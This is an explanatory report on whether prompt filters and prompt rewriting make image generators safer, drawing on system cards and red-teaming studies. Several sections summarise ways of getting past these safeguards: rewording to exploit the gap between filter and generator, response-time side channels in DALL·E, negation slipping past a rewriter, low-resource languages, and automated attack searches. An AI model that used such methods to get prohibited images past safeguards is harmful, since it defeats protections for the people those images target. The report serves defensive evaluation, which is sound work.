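# Whether prompt filters and prompt rewriting make image generators safer

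## How image generators check and change prompts

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion images a week with its products. Some users ask for pictures that AI companies forbid, such as sexual images, gore or fake photographs of real people.

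One way to stop harmful images is through prompt-level interventions, which block, rewrite or add to a prompt before the image is made. Handling a prompt takes far less computing than making an image, and developers can change these measures without changing the generator. Their weakness is that they work from the description rather than the picture. Users can also reword a failed prompt or try another tool, so it is unclear how much harm these measures prevent and how much they only displace.

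### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone types "a glass of blood orange juice on a kitchen table" into a chat assistant. In ChatGPT, a language model reads the prompt first and can either refuse in the conversation or send a request to the image tool. A prompt filter, which may be anything from a word list to a large classifier, decides whether to block the text. A language model may then replace the text with a longer version that adds details such as morning light and condensation on the glass.

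Rewriting like this is often meant to improve how images look, not to make them safer. Google's Imagen generator has a rewriter that adds detail to prompts to get better pictures. It is on by default in four versions of Imagen 3 and 4, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a page for developers. The service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so people who send longer prompts cannot check what the generator received. If a worrying word has no effect on the image, an outside tester may be unable to tell whether a safety measure or a cosmetic rewrite was responsible.

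The text encoder then turns the prompt into numbers. It cuts the text into words and word fragments and gives each a long list of numbers that depends on its neighbours, so "orange" after "blood" gets different numbers from "orange" after "bright". The generator receives the prompt only as these numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the encoded prompt to guide every step. In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the process as y ~ M(p, z), where the model M draws an image y from the prompt p and a random starting point z. Because z changes each time, the same prompt can give a harmless picture on one attempt and a forbidden one on the next.

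Some recent generators are multimodal language models, which take in or produce images as well as text. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, but its successor is built into the language model GPT-4o and, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains, can also transform an image the user supplies. Checks then need to cover the image as well as the text, because a bland instruction can do harm when it comes with a photograph of a classmate.

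The last step is the output check, a classifier that inspects the finished image and can withhold it. Here it should detect a red drink on a table and allow the image.

### Ways of blocking or changing a prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a blacklist that rejects any prompt containing a listed word. If "blood" is on the list, the filter blocks requests for a picture of blood orange juice or a poster for a clinic's blood donation day. It still allows a prompt for a gruesome scene if the description uses none of the listed words.

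A text classifier scores the whole prompt instead. Developers train it on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, and it refuses any prompt whose score passes a threshold. The juice prompt should pass, since nothing else in it suggests injury. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also refuses more harmless ones. In a newer variant, a general language model checks whether the prompt breaks a set of written rules.

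*MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on these defences, describes word lists, classifiers and a third kind of filter, such as LatentGuard, that checks the prompt after it has been encoded. This filter tests whether the numbers the text encoder produces for the prompt are close to those for a forbidden idea. "Blood orange juice" should be close to fruit and breakfast and far from wounds. Because the filter uses much the same representation as the generator, a synonym that leads the generator to the same picture has a fair chance of triggering the filter too. The filter needs access to the encoder, which only the developer has in a closed product.

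Prompt rewriting for safety replaces the user's text with a milder version. If a history teacher asks for "the field of Waterloo after the battle, with blood on the grass", the rewriter might send the image generator "the field of Waterloo at dusk, with broken drums and exhausted soldiers". The teacher then gets a picture, whereas a filter might have blocked the request.

A safety soft prompt adds learned numbers to the encoded prompt without changing its words. The developer optimises these numbers so that the generator produces harmless pictures from harmful prompts and otherwise changes as little as possible. The numbers act like extra, made-up words. PromptGuard, the system that Ye and colleagues cite, learns separate "pseudowords" for different types of harmful content and combines them. The teacher's prompt would still mention blood, but the picture would show less of it on the grass.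 Ye and colleagues class PromptGuard with methods that remove concepts from the generator, but this report counts it as a prompt-level intervention because it steers the generator through the prompt.

The person who wanted orange juice knows at once that the filter refused, but the teacher may never find out that a rewriter or a soft prompt removed the blood, and may conclude that the generator is bad at battlefields. Counting refusals therefore leaves out every mistake caused by rewriting or soft prompts.

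### Output checks and safety training

Prompt-level measures need something to stand against, and the two natural comparisons are the output check and safety training of the generator.

An output check examines the generated image, so it can detect nudity whether the user asked for it in plain English, in verse or in Danish. Wen and colleagues list several classifiers that researchers use for this, including NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which covers a wider range of inappropriate content. They also describe cross-modal checks, which assess the prompt and the image together. One drawback of output checks is that the company has already paid to generate the images it rejects. A classifier for nudity or gore is also of little use when the problem with a picture is who will see it and what they will take it for.

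Safety training changes what the generator can or will draw. The developer may remove sexual images from the training data, or train the finished model further until it no longer produces a given concept, as ESD, a method cited by Wen and colleagues, does with diffusion models. Safe Latent Diffusion, also in their survey, steers the noise removal away from inappropriate content. Safety training is in principle the most thorough approach, because clever wording can't produce a picture that the generator is unable to make. But a developer who wants to change the rules has to change the model, and the change affects every user, including the medical illustrator.

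### What OpenAI and Google say they use

Commercial products combine all of these methods. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov et al., 2026), a study of how to test current generators for weaknesses, describes DALL·E 3, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 as layered systems of prompt classifiers, output moderation and safety-trained models.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the most informative account from a developer, describes that model's safeguards and how OpenAI tested them. Classifiers check a request before it goes to the image model. A multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules then checks all text and images that enter the image tool, and later checks the finished picture. To test these layers, OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to produce violations, then worked out which layer would have caught each violating image. An automated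 grader decided which images were violations, by consensus over ten judgements. The image model has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
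| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the prompt layer is the weaker of the two, but it caught 60 of the 87 images that the image layer missed, or about two thirds, leaving 27. If the two layers made mistakes independently, both would be expected to miss about 20 images, so they have only a modest tendency to miss the same ones.

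OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so it produced harmful images less than a third as often as the other mode. The prompt layer caught a smaller share of the harmful images that remained, quite possibly because training had dealt with the obvious requests and left the subtle ones. In both modes, about 99% of the test images were either harmless or caught.

These figures do not include the harmless pictures that the layers would have stopped, so a filter that refuses everything would score perfectly on this table. An earlier test, described in the GPT-4o card, also measured refusals of permitted requests. OpenAI (2025) replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding forbidden output and 0.941 for not refusing permitted requests. When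 OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, the safety score rose to 0.971 and the permitted-request score fell to 0.856. Some loss of this kind is expected, because a request must pass every layer, and adding one that only blocks can never let more requests through, whether harmful or harmless.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a first check in which a language model applies the policy, and a further step that analyses uploaded images and prompts together to find malicious edits. In a set of hostile prompts, 1.09% and 1.41% led to a forbidden image with the two versions of the new model, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant.

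Google publishes less about results and more about what customers will notice. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, filters check prompts, uploaded images and generated images for categories such as violence and sexual content. Customers get an error message when the filters block a prompt, and fewer images than they requested when the filters block an output. For Gemini's image models, Google Cloud documents separate signals for harmful prompts and harmful responses, with codes that identify the category and whether the filter acted on input or output. This helps outside testers, who can otherwise only guess which layer blocked a request.

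Customers can also adjust some of these safety checks. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes options to set the level of filtering or to block pictures of people or faces. Kharlapenko and colleagues found two moderation levels in the developer interface to OpenAI's GPT-Image models, one much more permissive than the default. Test results for GPT-Image or Imagen are therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report which settings they used.

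*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for one of Google's image generators, lists the training measures of dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside product-level safety filters. It gives no figures for how much any of them contributes.

### Explicit, violent and deceptive images

Explicit images show nudity or sexual acts. Violent images show injury, gore or self-harm. Both kinds of content are visible in the image itself, and viewers can usually tell whether they are there, though they disagree more than one might expect. Kharlapenko and colleagues had annotators label about 1,300 images and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate.

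Deceptive images could lead viewers to believe something false about real people, places or events. Judging whether an image is deceptive requires knowing how it will be used as well as what it shows. A photorealistic image of a flooded city square deceives nobody in the storyboard for a disaster film, but the same image is a hoax if someone posts it with a false caption during a real storm. The prompt may or may not reveal the intended use.

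What counts as a violation therefore depends on each company's rules, and the companies also categorize violations differently. OpenAI's rules forbid convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, but its Images 2.5 results have no row for deception. They have a row for "political" images and put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other", along with religious satire. The safety policies in Google DeepMind's model card cover sexual content, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and bad medical advice. They don't list deceptive images as a category, though the card also refers to a separate, broader policy on prohibited uses.

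This may partly explain why the Images 2.5 results differ so much by category. For the model that OpenAI calls Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the hostile prompts in the sexual category, and 10.4% led to a harmless picture. In the political category, the safeguards blocked only 9.2%, and 90.4% led to a picture that the automated grader passed as harmless. Perhaps the generator tones political requests down, or perhaps OpenAI's policy permits most of what came out, in which case a stricter company would have counted the same images as failures.

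### Measuring success and error

An adversarial prompt is one whose wording gets it past the safeguards and still yields a prohibited image. Wen and colleagues do not count an attack as successful if the prompt gets past the safeguards but the image is benign. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image. To interpret it, one must know what counts as an attempt and who decided that the image was prohibited.

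Kharlapenko and colleagues generate three images from each prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one of them breaks the rules. If each image independently had a 3% chance of doing so, the success rate per prompt would be 1 − 0.97³, or almost 9%, so the same generator could correctly be reported as having a rate of 3% per image or almost 9% per prompt.

The judge, meaning the person or classifier that decides whether an image breaks the rules, can matter far more. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an earlier attack method on their own test system, the original type of judge counted 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) as successful. When they rescored the same images with a judge they had calibrated against human labels, only 5 counted as successful. Some popular judges miss violations instead. On DALL·E 3, NudeNet found only 8% of the images that human annotators had labelled explicit.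 If the same classifier serves as both output check and judge, any prohibited image that the check misses will also be missed in the scoring.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts or images that a safeguard wrongly flags. At 4 billion images a week, a filter that wrongly stopped even one harmless request in a hundred would refuse about 40 million pictures a week. Complaints illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it happens. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user says that the image filter blocks entire categories of clothing and has made the tool useless for fashion work.

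### Preventing harm or moving it

Prompt-level interventions may reduce the total number of harmful images, or they may only move the requests elsewhere. A filter's catch rate can't show which is true, because it measures what happens to individual prompts and not what people do next.

A route is one way of making a harmful request, such as plain English, a reworded prompt, another language, an uploaded image or a different tool. Suppose plain English prompts would produce 100 harmful images and a new filter stops 80 of them. Some of the people it refuses try again, producing 20 images by rewording their prompts and 10 with another company's generator. The displaced share is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, and the net reduction is 50 images. In general, if a measure prevents P images on one route and a share d of them returns by others, the net reduction is P × (1 − d). The claim that filters only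 move requests implies that d is close to 1. This is a strong claim, since rewording takes persistence and switching tools takes some knowledge. Any safety figure that excludes attempts after the first refusal is calculated as if d were zero.

Traceability matters as well as the number of images. OpenAI marks images from its own products with provenance data and an invisible watermark. Someone who switches to a tool without such marks may produce a version of the same fake that is harder to trace.

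The two parts of d also need different evidence. Anyone with an account can test whether a refused request succeeds when reworded, translated or made with an upload. Only data on what people do after a refusal can show whether real users try these workarounds and how many leave for another product.

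## Why checking the words does not settle what the picture shows

Any harm lies in the picture, but a prompt filter runs before the picture exists, so it can only predict what the generator will draw.

Every prompt has some chance of producing a harmful image. A perfect filter would block every prompt for which that chance is high and allow the rest. A real filter blocks some low-risk prompts and allows some high-risk ones. Better training makes these mistakes less common, but there are reasons to think it will never eliminate them.

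One reason is that the starting noise varies, so many prompts produce a harmful image only some of the time. Suppose 1,000 people send prompts that each have a 10% chance of producing one (q = 0.1). Allowing them all produces about 100 harmful images, while blocking them all prevents about 900 harmless ones. Even a filter with the exact value of q would have to choose between these outcomes, whereas an output check could sort the images one by one.

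The value of q also depends on the generator, not just the words. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model on collections of pictures that differed in size and in how many unsafe pictures they contained. They had four classifiers judge 10,000 images from each model. The share of unsafe images rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, and the difference appeared only with adversarial prompts. Even after they removed every training picture that any of the classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the generated images were unsafe. A safety-trained text encoder reduced this to 9.6%, so much of the remaining risk seems to lie in the part of the model that draws. A filter that suits one generator may therefore be wrong for another, even if users type the same prompts.

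### The filter-generator discrepancy

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a further source of error, which it calls the filter-generator discrepancy. The filter uses a prompt to decide whether to allow or block it, while the generator uses the same prompt to guide the drawing. The two usually split text into fragments by different rules and encode it with different models, so a change of wording can affect one much more than the other.

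In their notation, A_F(x, c) is how recognisable a visual concept c is to the filter in prompt x, and A_G(x, c) is the same for the generator. A reworded prompt x′ exploits the discrepancy when

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c).

A filter can miss a concept that the generator still picks up. This can happen with a single unfamiliar word if the two components split it differently. It can also happen with whole sentences, because a filter built on a language model takes grammar into account, while CLIP, a widely used text encoder trained to match pictures with captions, responds mostly to which words are present.

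To test the idea, Li and colleagues took 150 prompts for forbidden images, 120 of them sexual, and had a program reword them using public stand-ins for the filter and the encoder. The program never contacted the six systems under attack, which paired each of two prompt filters with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models that anyone can download. None of the six had an output check.

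On average, 62.3% of the reworded prompts passed the filter, but only 23.6% of all the reworded prompts produced an unsafe image at the first attempt according to one image classifier, and 26.0% according to another. By either count, around three in five of the prompts that passed the filter did not produce an unsafe image at the first attempt. An older attack method got 59.3% of its prompts past one of the filters, but no more than 17.3% produced an unsafe image, even with four images per prompt.

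These results partly support the theory. The filter and generator do represent some prompts differently, but wording that keeps the filter from detecting an idea often keeps the generator from depicting it too. The size of the gap also depends on the filter. A small text classifier let through 75.3% of the reworded prompts, while ShieldGemma, a filter based on a language model, let through 49.3%. Li and colleagues suggest making the filter's representation more like the generator's, which is the idea behind filters that check the encoded prompt.

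They also tried OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which accepted 93.3% of the prompts and produced an unsafe image on the first attempt for 22.2%. With four images per prompt, the success rate was 26.7% according to one classifier and 40.0% according to the other. These percentages are all multiples of 1/45, so the sample was probably just 45 prompts. OpenAI plans to shut this model down in February 2027.

### What response times revealed about DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

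Outsiders can't normally see how the filters in a commercial product fit together. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, worked out much of the arrangement in two OpenAI generators from how long refusals took. Their findings are now historical, because OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its developer interface on 12 May 2026, according to its list of retired models, *Deprecations*. The DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT lasted until the end of August, according to *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* in Tom's Guide. The study is still the most detailed outside look at how a company's prompt-level measures interacted.

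The method works because some checks are much faster than others. Looking up a word in a list takes a fraction of a second, while making an image takes many seconds. A quick refusal therefore suggests a fast check near the start, and a slow one suggests a check on the finished image.

For DALL·E 2, the researchers picked 25 words and names that the system always refused, including names of political leaders, and alternated each with a misspelled version. DALL·E 2 consistently refused the correct spellings within a quarter of a second. It also refused the misspellings, but the delays were longer and more variable. The system probably used a word list to catch exact matches, then a slower filter to catch the rest, perhaps by comparing the encoded prompt with forbidden ideas.

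DALL·E 3's quickest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2, which suggests either a slower first filter or a language model that rewrote the prompt before any filter checked it. Most of DALL·E 3's refusals came within five seconds. A small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for delivering a finished image, as one would expect if a filter checked the image after it was generated.

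ChatGPT's web interface leaked the rewritten prompt by sending it to the user's browser without displaying it, so Villa and colleagues could time the rewriting and the drawing separately. Across 362 harmless requests, a cutoff at 4.8 seconds separated the two stages almost perfectly. In the 40 error messages they then collected, those about the content policy tended to come early, while vague ones about an "issue" came only after the cutoff. Users probably saw the vague message when an output check rejected their picture.

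A comparison of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 showed that OpenAI had not simply reused its old filters. Of 84 adversarial prompts sent to both, DALL·E 2 alone refused 8 and DALL·E 3 alone refused 11. DALL·E 3 also sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the same text, or the reverse. Villa and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the rewriting model, which produced different text each time.

Prompt rewriting worked as an unannounced safety measure. OpenAI's text moderation classifier scored 33 English adversarial prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted, both before and after rewriting. Scores for harmful content fell by 64% on average, with a median fall of 84%. Because the classifier rates only text, these scores show that the wording became milder but are weaker evidence about the pictures.

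The same rewriting step created a new mismatch between how the language model and the text encoder handled negation. OpenAI instructed the language model to keep the names of public figures out of the prompts it wrote. The model processed negation correctly, so it allowed requests to leave someone out of a picture. The text encoder barely registered the negation, and the generator could then draw what the sentence excluded. In a public version of CLIP, a sentence and its negation had a similarity of 95.6%. This evidence is weaker than the timing results because it consists of only this score and two example images, with no success rate. But it illustrates a general difficulty with rewriting. A safety step that processes language more accurately than the encoder can approve a sentence that the rest of the system interprets differently.

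The last gap was in language coverage. Villa and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with 42 prompts, each phrased three ways in 27 languages, for a total of 3,402 requests. The model tended to accept more requests in languages with few pages on the web, although acceptance varied widely among those languages. An automated classifier counted more than 2.3 times as many harmful images from Yiddish prompts as from English ones, and more than 1.4 times as many from Maori prompts. The exact ratios are unreliable because each language had at most 126 requests.

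The researchers proposed six countermeasures:

- delay refusals so that they take as long as successful requests
- delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation once the generator has used it
- send less internal information to the user's browser
- translate prompts in less common languages, or have the model reason through a translation, before checking them
- remember refused prompts for a while, so that repeating one fails immediately
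- use the same filters on older and newer generators

Of these, translation most directly improves the filter's predictions, while the first three mainly make its errors harder to find. Villa and colleagues told OpenAI about the leak in October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

### When innocent prompts yield unsafe images

The prompts discussed so far came from people or programs trying to disguise a forbidden request. If a prompt's wording is generally an unreliable guide to the picture it produces, some prompts that nobody would object to should also lead to harmful pictures. Two studies from 2024 looked for such prompts.

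*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition to find prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe images. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any they considered harmful. They tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Five professional raters then assessed each pair, as did automated text and image classifiers.

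In 657 prompt-image pairs, both the text classifiers and a majority of the raters considered the prompt safe, but the raters judged 64.1% of the images, or about 420, unsafe. Participants submitted only the failures they had found, so this percentage doesn't measure how often innocent prompts produce unsafe images. It does show that such prompts exist, and that having a person read the text more strictly would not have caught them.

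In the published breakdown, raters judged roughly 1,070 images unsafe. The text classifiers had flagged the prompts for about 20% of these images, while the image classifiers flagged about 86% of the images themselves. Prompts that the text classifiers flagged led to unsafe images 60% of the time, compared with 74% for unflagged prompts. The competition was designed to reward prompts that looked safe, so ordinary prompts would be easier for text classifiers to classify correctly.

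*ART* (2024) automated the search. One language model wrote prompts that were meant to look harmless, and a second model examined the resulting image and suggested changes. Four text classifiers then checked each prompt. If it passed, Stable Diffusion made five images from it, and the attempt counted as a success if any of six image classifiers flagged at least one. Success rates were 56% to 63% on three versions of Stable Diffusion, all without output checks. Ordinary photo captions counted as successes 6.3% of the time on one of those versions.

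The paper presents this as a danger to "benign users", which overstates the risk to them. The program was aiming at categories such as violence and self-harm, and it had dozens of rounds to reach them. The figure for ordinary captions is closer to what a harmless user would experience, but even that may be too high, because *ART* attributes it mainly to oversensitive classifiers.

When people later checked this kind of result, they found a much lower success rate than a machine judge had. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) reran the *ART* method on newer systems. On FLUX, another openly available generator, the method's success rate was 43.8% according to one machine judge and 0.8% according to Google's SafeSearch, which covers fewer kinds of harm. Three trained annotators also reviewed a sample of prompts and images,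 and a majority agreed in only 5.5% of FLUX cases that the prompt looked benign and the image was harmful. Part of the difference is that the machine judges counted a success if one image out of three was harmful, while the annotators rated single images.

Innocent prompts seem able to produce unsafe images, but the machine-judged rates are probably weak evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users.

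### Layers and retries

An unreliable forecast can still be worth having. A prompt filter seldom works alone, and getting past it takes effort.

If one layer misses a share m₁ of harmful requests, a second misses m₂, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss m₁ × m₂. Two such layers that each miss 10% would together miss only 1%. Real layers can come close to independence. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for harms that depend on cultural knowledge, reports how many prompts passed a prompt filter, an image filter and both. On one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 92.1% of the control prompts passed the prompt filter and 91.4% passed the image filter. If the two filters were independent, 84.2% would be expected to pass both, and 83.6% did.

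The two layers were nearly independent, but each let through nearly all the prompts, so together they still stopped few. Culture-specific prompts, which carry fewer obvious cues, passed both layers 94.4% of the time. OpenAI's layers for Images 2.0 were also nearly independent, but each was far stronger, so together they missed much less.

Wen and colleagues give a geometric reason why combining filters should help. They treat each prompt as a point in a space, where each filter accepts the points in some region. An attack has to find a point that lies inside all these regions and still carries the harmful meaning. A change that satisfies one filter can make another more likely to block the prompt, for example by removing a telltale word but making the picture more graphic. The usable area is therefore small, irregular and hard to hit by accident, but a program that learns from each attempt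 can search for it. Wen and colleagues' program reached a success rate of up to 99.63% against combined filters on an early version of Stable Diffusion.

How much protection a low success rate gives thus depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 20% chance of getting past a safeguard (p = 0.2), ten tries succeed at least once 89% of the time, and the first success takes five tries on average. A test with one attempt per prompt can therefore make the safeguard look stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying.

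Attempts are often not independent, though, and this usually helps the defender. A word list blocks the same words every time, so trying a listed word ten times is no better than trying it once. People and prompts also differ. If a 20% success rate means that one user in five knows a method that always works and the other four have no chance, ten tries still succeed for only 20% of users. In Li and colleagues' results, most prompts that failed with one image also failed with four. The average success rate was 23.6% with one image per prompt and 29.2% with four, whereas four independent images would have raised it to about 66%.

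A user can learn from a refusal, so the next wording may be better than the last. The automated search by Ma and colleagues uses every rejection as feedback, and an attacker could have used the response times that Villa and colleagues measured to estimate roughly how many checks a prompt had passed. Automation also makes repeated attempts less work, since a round of the *ART* search takes about 20 seconds, including generating the image. The company can counter this by keeping a record of refused prompts or suspending accounts.

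### How many images come back: a worked example

The displaced share brings these quantities together. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people each send one plainly worded request, and without a filter these would produce 600 harmful images. A filter stops 90% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, which prevents 540 harmful images and leaves 60. Of the 900 people refused, 30%, or 270, reword their request once, and each has a 20% chance of getting a harmful image, so they produce 54. The displaced share, meaning the fraction of prevented images that rewording replaces, is 54 ÷ 540, or 10%. The total has fallen from 600 to 114.

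The table shows what happens if the same 270 people try more times, assuming that the tries are independent. It counts only one image per person, as if everyone stopped after succeeding.

| Tries per person | Chance of at least one success | Images that return | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54 | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 97 | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 182 | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 241 | 45% |

If each person tried ten times, nearly half of the 540 blocked images would return, which is a serious loss. Filters would merely shift harm only if the displaced share were 100%, and under these assumptions more tries cannot raise it that high. Even if all 270 people succeeded, the share would be 50%. For all 540 images to return, 60% of the refused users would have to keep trying until they succeeded.

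The displaced share depends on the counting rule. If the 270 people made all ten tries regardless of the results, they would make an average of two harmful images each, or 540 in total, and the displaced share would be 100%. But that compares ten tries with a filter to a single request without a filter. People this determined would presumably have made more than one image each without the filter, so it would also have prevented more than 540.

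The example covers only rewording, and any images made with an upload or another company's generator would add to the share. It also shows why attack success rates alone can't settle the matter. If each user who tries again does so only once, halving the share of refused users who try again cuts the number of returning images from 54 to 27, the same reduction as halving the success rate.

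## Benchmark tests of filters and rewriting on harmful prompts

Prompt filters and prompt rewriting look most effective in tests that use a fixed list of harmful prompts. These benchmarks run the list through an image generator with and without the safeguard and compare the pictures. They estimate how much harm the safeguard prevents on those prompts, but not how much of that harm users would still produce another way, because nobody in the test rewords a prompt after a refusal.

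### Filters on 6,432 harmful prompts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared filters across many types of harm in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They read the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies and sorted the forbidden content into 14 subcategories under six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity.

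The researchers started with 12,251 prompts, some from older collections and some written by the language model GPT-4o. They used a language model to make each prompt's harmful content clear, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o proposed a subcategory for each prompt, and people checked its choice. The researchers made four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and kept the prompt only if people found the intended harmful element in the pictures. This left 6,432 prompts, each with a note on what made its pictures harmful, such as a visible weapon or a masked person looting jewellery.

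The judge was a small multimodal language model that read this note and decided whether a new picture contained the harmful element. It recognised 91.8% of harmful test images with the note and 71.0% with only a general definition of the category. For illegal trade, it recognised 86.0% with the note and 2.4% with only the definition. Each prompt produced two images and counted as a success if at least one was harmful.

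For seven of the subcategories, the table shows the share of prompts that still led to a harmful image on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the model.

| Subcategory | No filter | Word list | Text classifier | Nudity classifier (image) | Q16 (image) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
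| Weapons and conflicts | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% | 81.6% | 36.5% | 18.1% |
| Drug crimes | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 72.6% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
| Political metaphor | 88.6% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 88.3% | 59.5% | 14.7% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% |

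The paper reports an average of 17.0% for the text classifier, but the classifier's 14 subcategory figures average 24.7%. The weapons row also contains a mistake if the combination blocks everything that any of its parts blocks, as one would expect.

Even so, both text filters did much better than both image filters, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that harm is generally easier to identify in prompts than in images. Their test gives only weak support for this. They built the word list from the benchmark itself, using GPT-4o to pick out keywords from the harmful prompts. For most subcategories, they kept the 20 most frequent keywords. For politicians, logos and cartoon characters, they kept every name that appeared. A list built this way should do well on the same prompts. Polishing had also made the harmful content more explicit in the wording, which helps any text filter.

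The image classifiers were tested on many kinds of content they were not designed to detect. They did reasonably well on the kinds they were designed for. The nudity classifier cut the success rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2%, and Q16 cut the rate for bloody content from 67.6% to 18.0%. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image layer caught more violations than the prompt layer.

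The text classifier is the fairer test of a prompt filter because it existed before the benchmark. It stopped nearly all explicit images, but 26.1% of the prompts for bloody content still produced it, and the classifier had little effect on logos.

These figures cover only harmful prompts, and the word list would probably block many harmless ones too. It includes "bag", "cash", "dirt", "smoke" and "taking", so it would block a request for a picture of a child taking apples out of a bag.

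### Rewriting instead of refusing

In another AAAI 2026 paper, *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues describe VALOR, a system that rewrites only the prompts it flags as risky.

VALOR looks for listed words and also encodes the prompt to measure how close it is to a set of unsafe phrases. A separate check looks for elements that are offensive only in combination, such as a solemn place and a sexual performance. Another parses the grammar for negation, because a generator may draw things the prompt says to leave out, as Villa and colleagues noticed with DALL·E 3. If no check flags the prompt, it goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise a language model writes a milder version, following instructions for that type of problem. If the picture still fails an image check, VALOR can add a request for a safe illustration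 style and regenerate the picture.

The main test used sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts from a public gallery of AI images. The table shows the share of unsafe images from four generators. The rewriter was a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Generator | Without VALOR | With VALOR |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32.1% | 7.3% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 21.3% | 0.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 27.8% | 2.0% |
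| PixArt-α | 6.3% | 0.0% |

These are large reductions. Nearly all the rates after rewriting are multiples of 1/150, so each was probably measured on about 150 prompts, which would make 0.7% a single image. With a 1.8-billion-parameter model as the rewriter, the share of unsafe images on Stable Diffusion XL was 9.3% instead of 0.7%.

Part of the improvement may come from the image check rather than the rewriting. Combining the two is common. *SPOT* (2026) also uses a language model to search for a nearby safer prompt and a vision model to check the resulting image. The image check is useful because, as *DTVI* (2026) explains, changing the text can suppress explicit wording but still leave nudity that the prompt only implies, for example through an art style. *DTVI* therefore also intervenes while the generator removes noise.

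Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests using captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and CLIP scores, which automatically measure how well a picture matches its text. VALOR scored 24.65, the same as the unprotected generator. RECE, which edits the generator to remove a concept, made almost the same share of I2P images safe (92.9%, against 92.7% for VALOR), but its score on the captions fell to 23.40. On this evidence, VALOR's advantage over RECE is that it doesn't reduce how well images match ordinary prompts.

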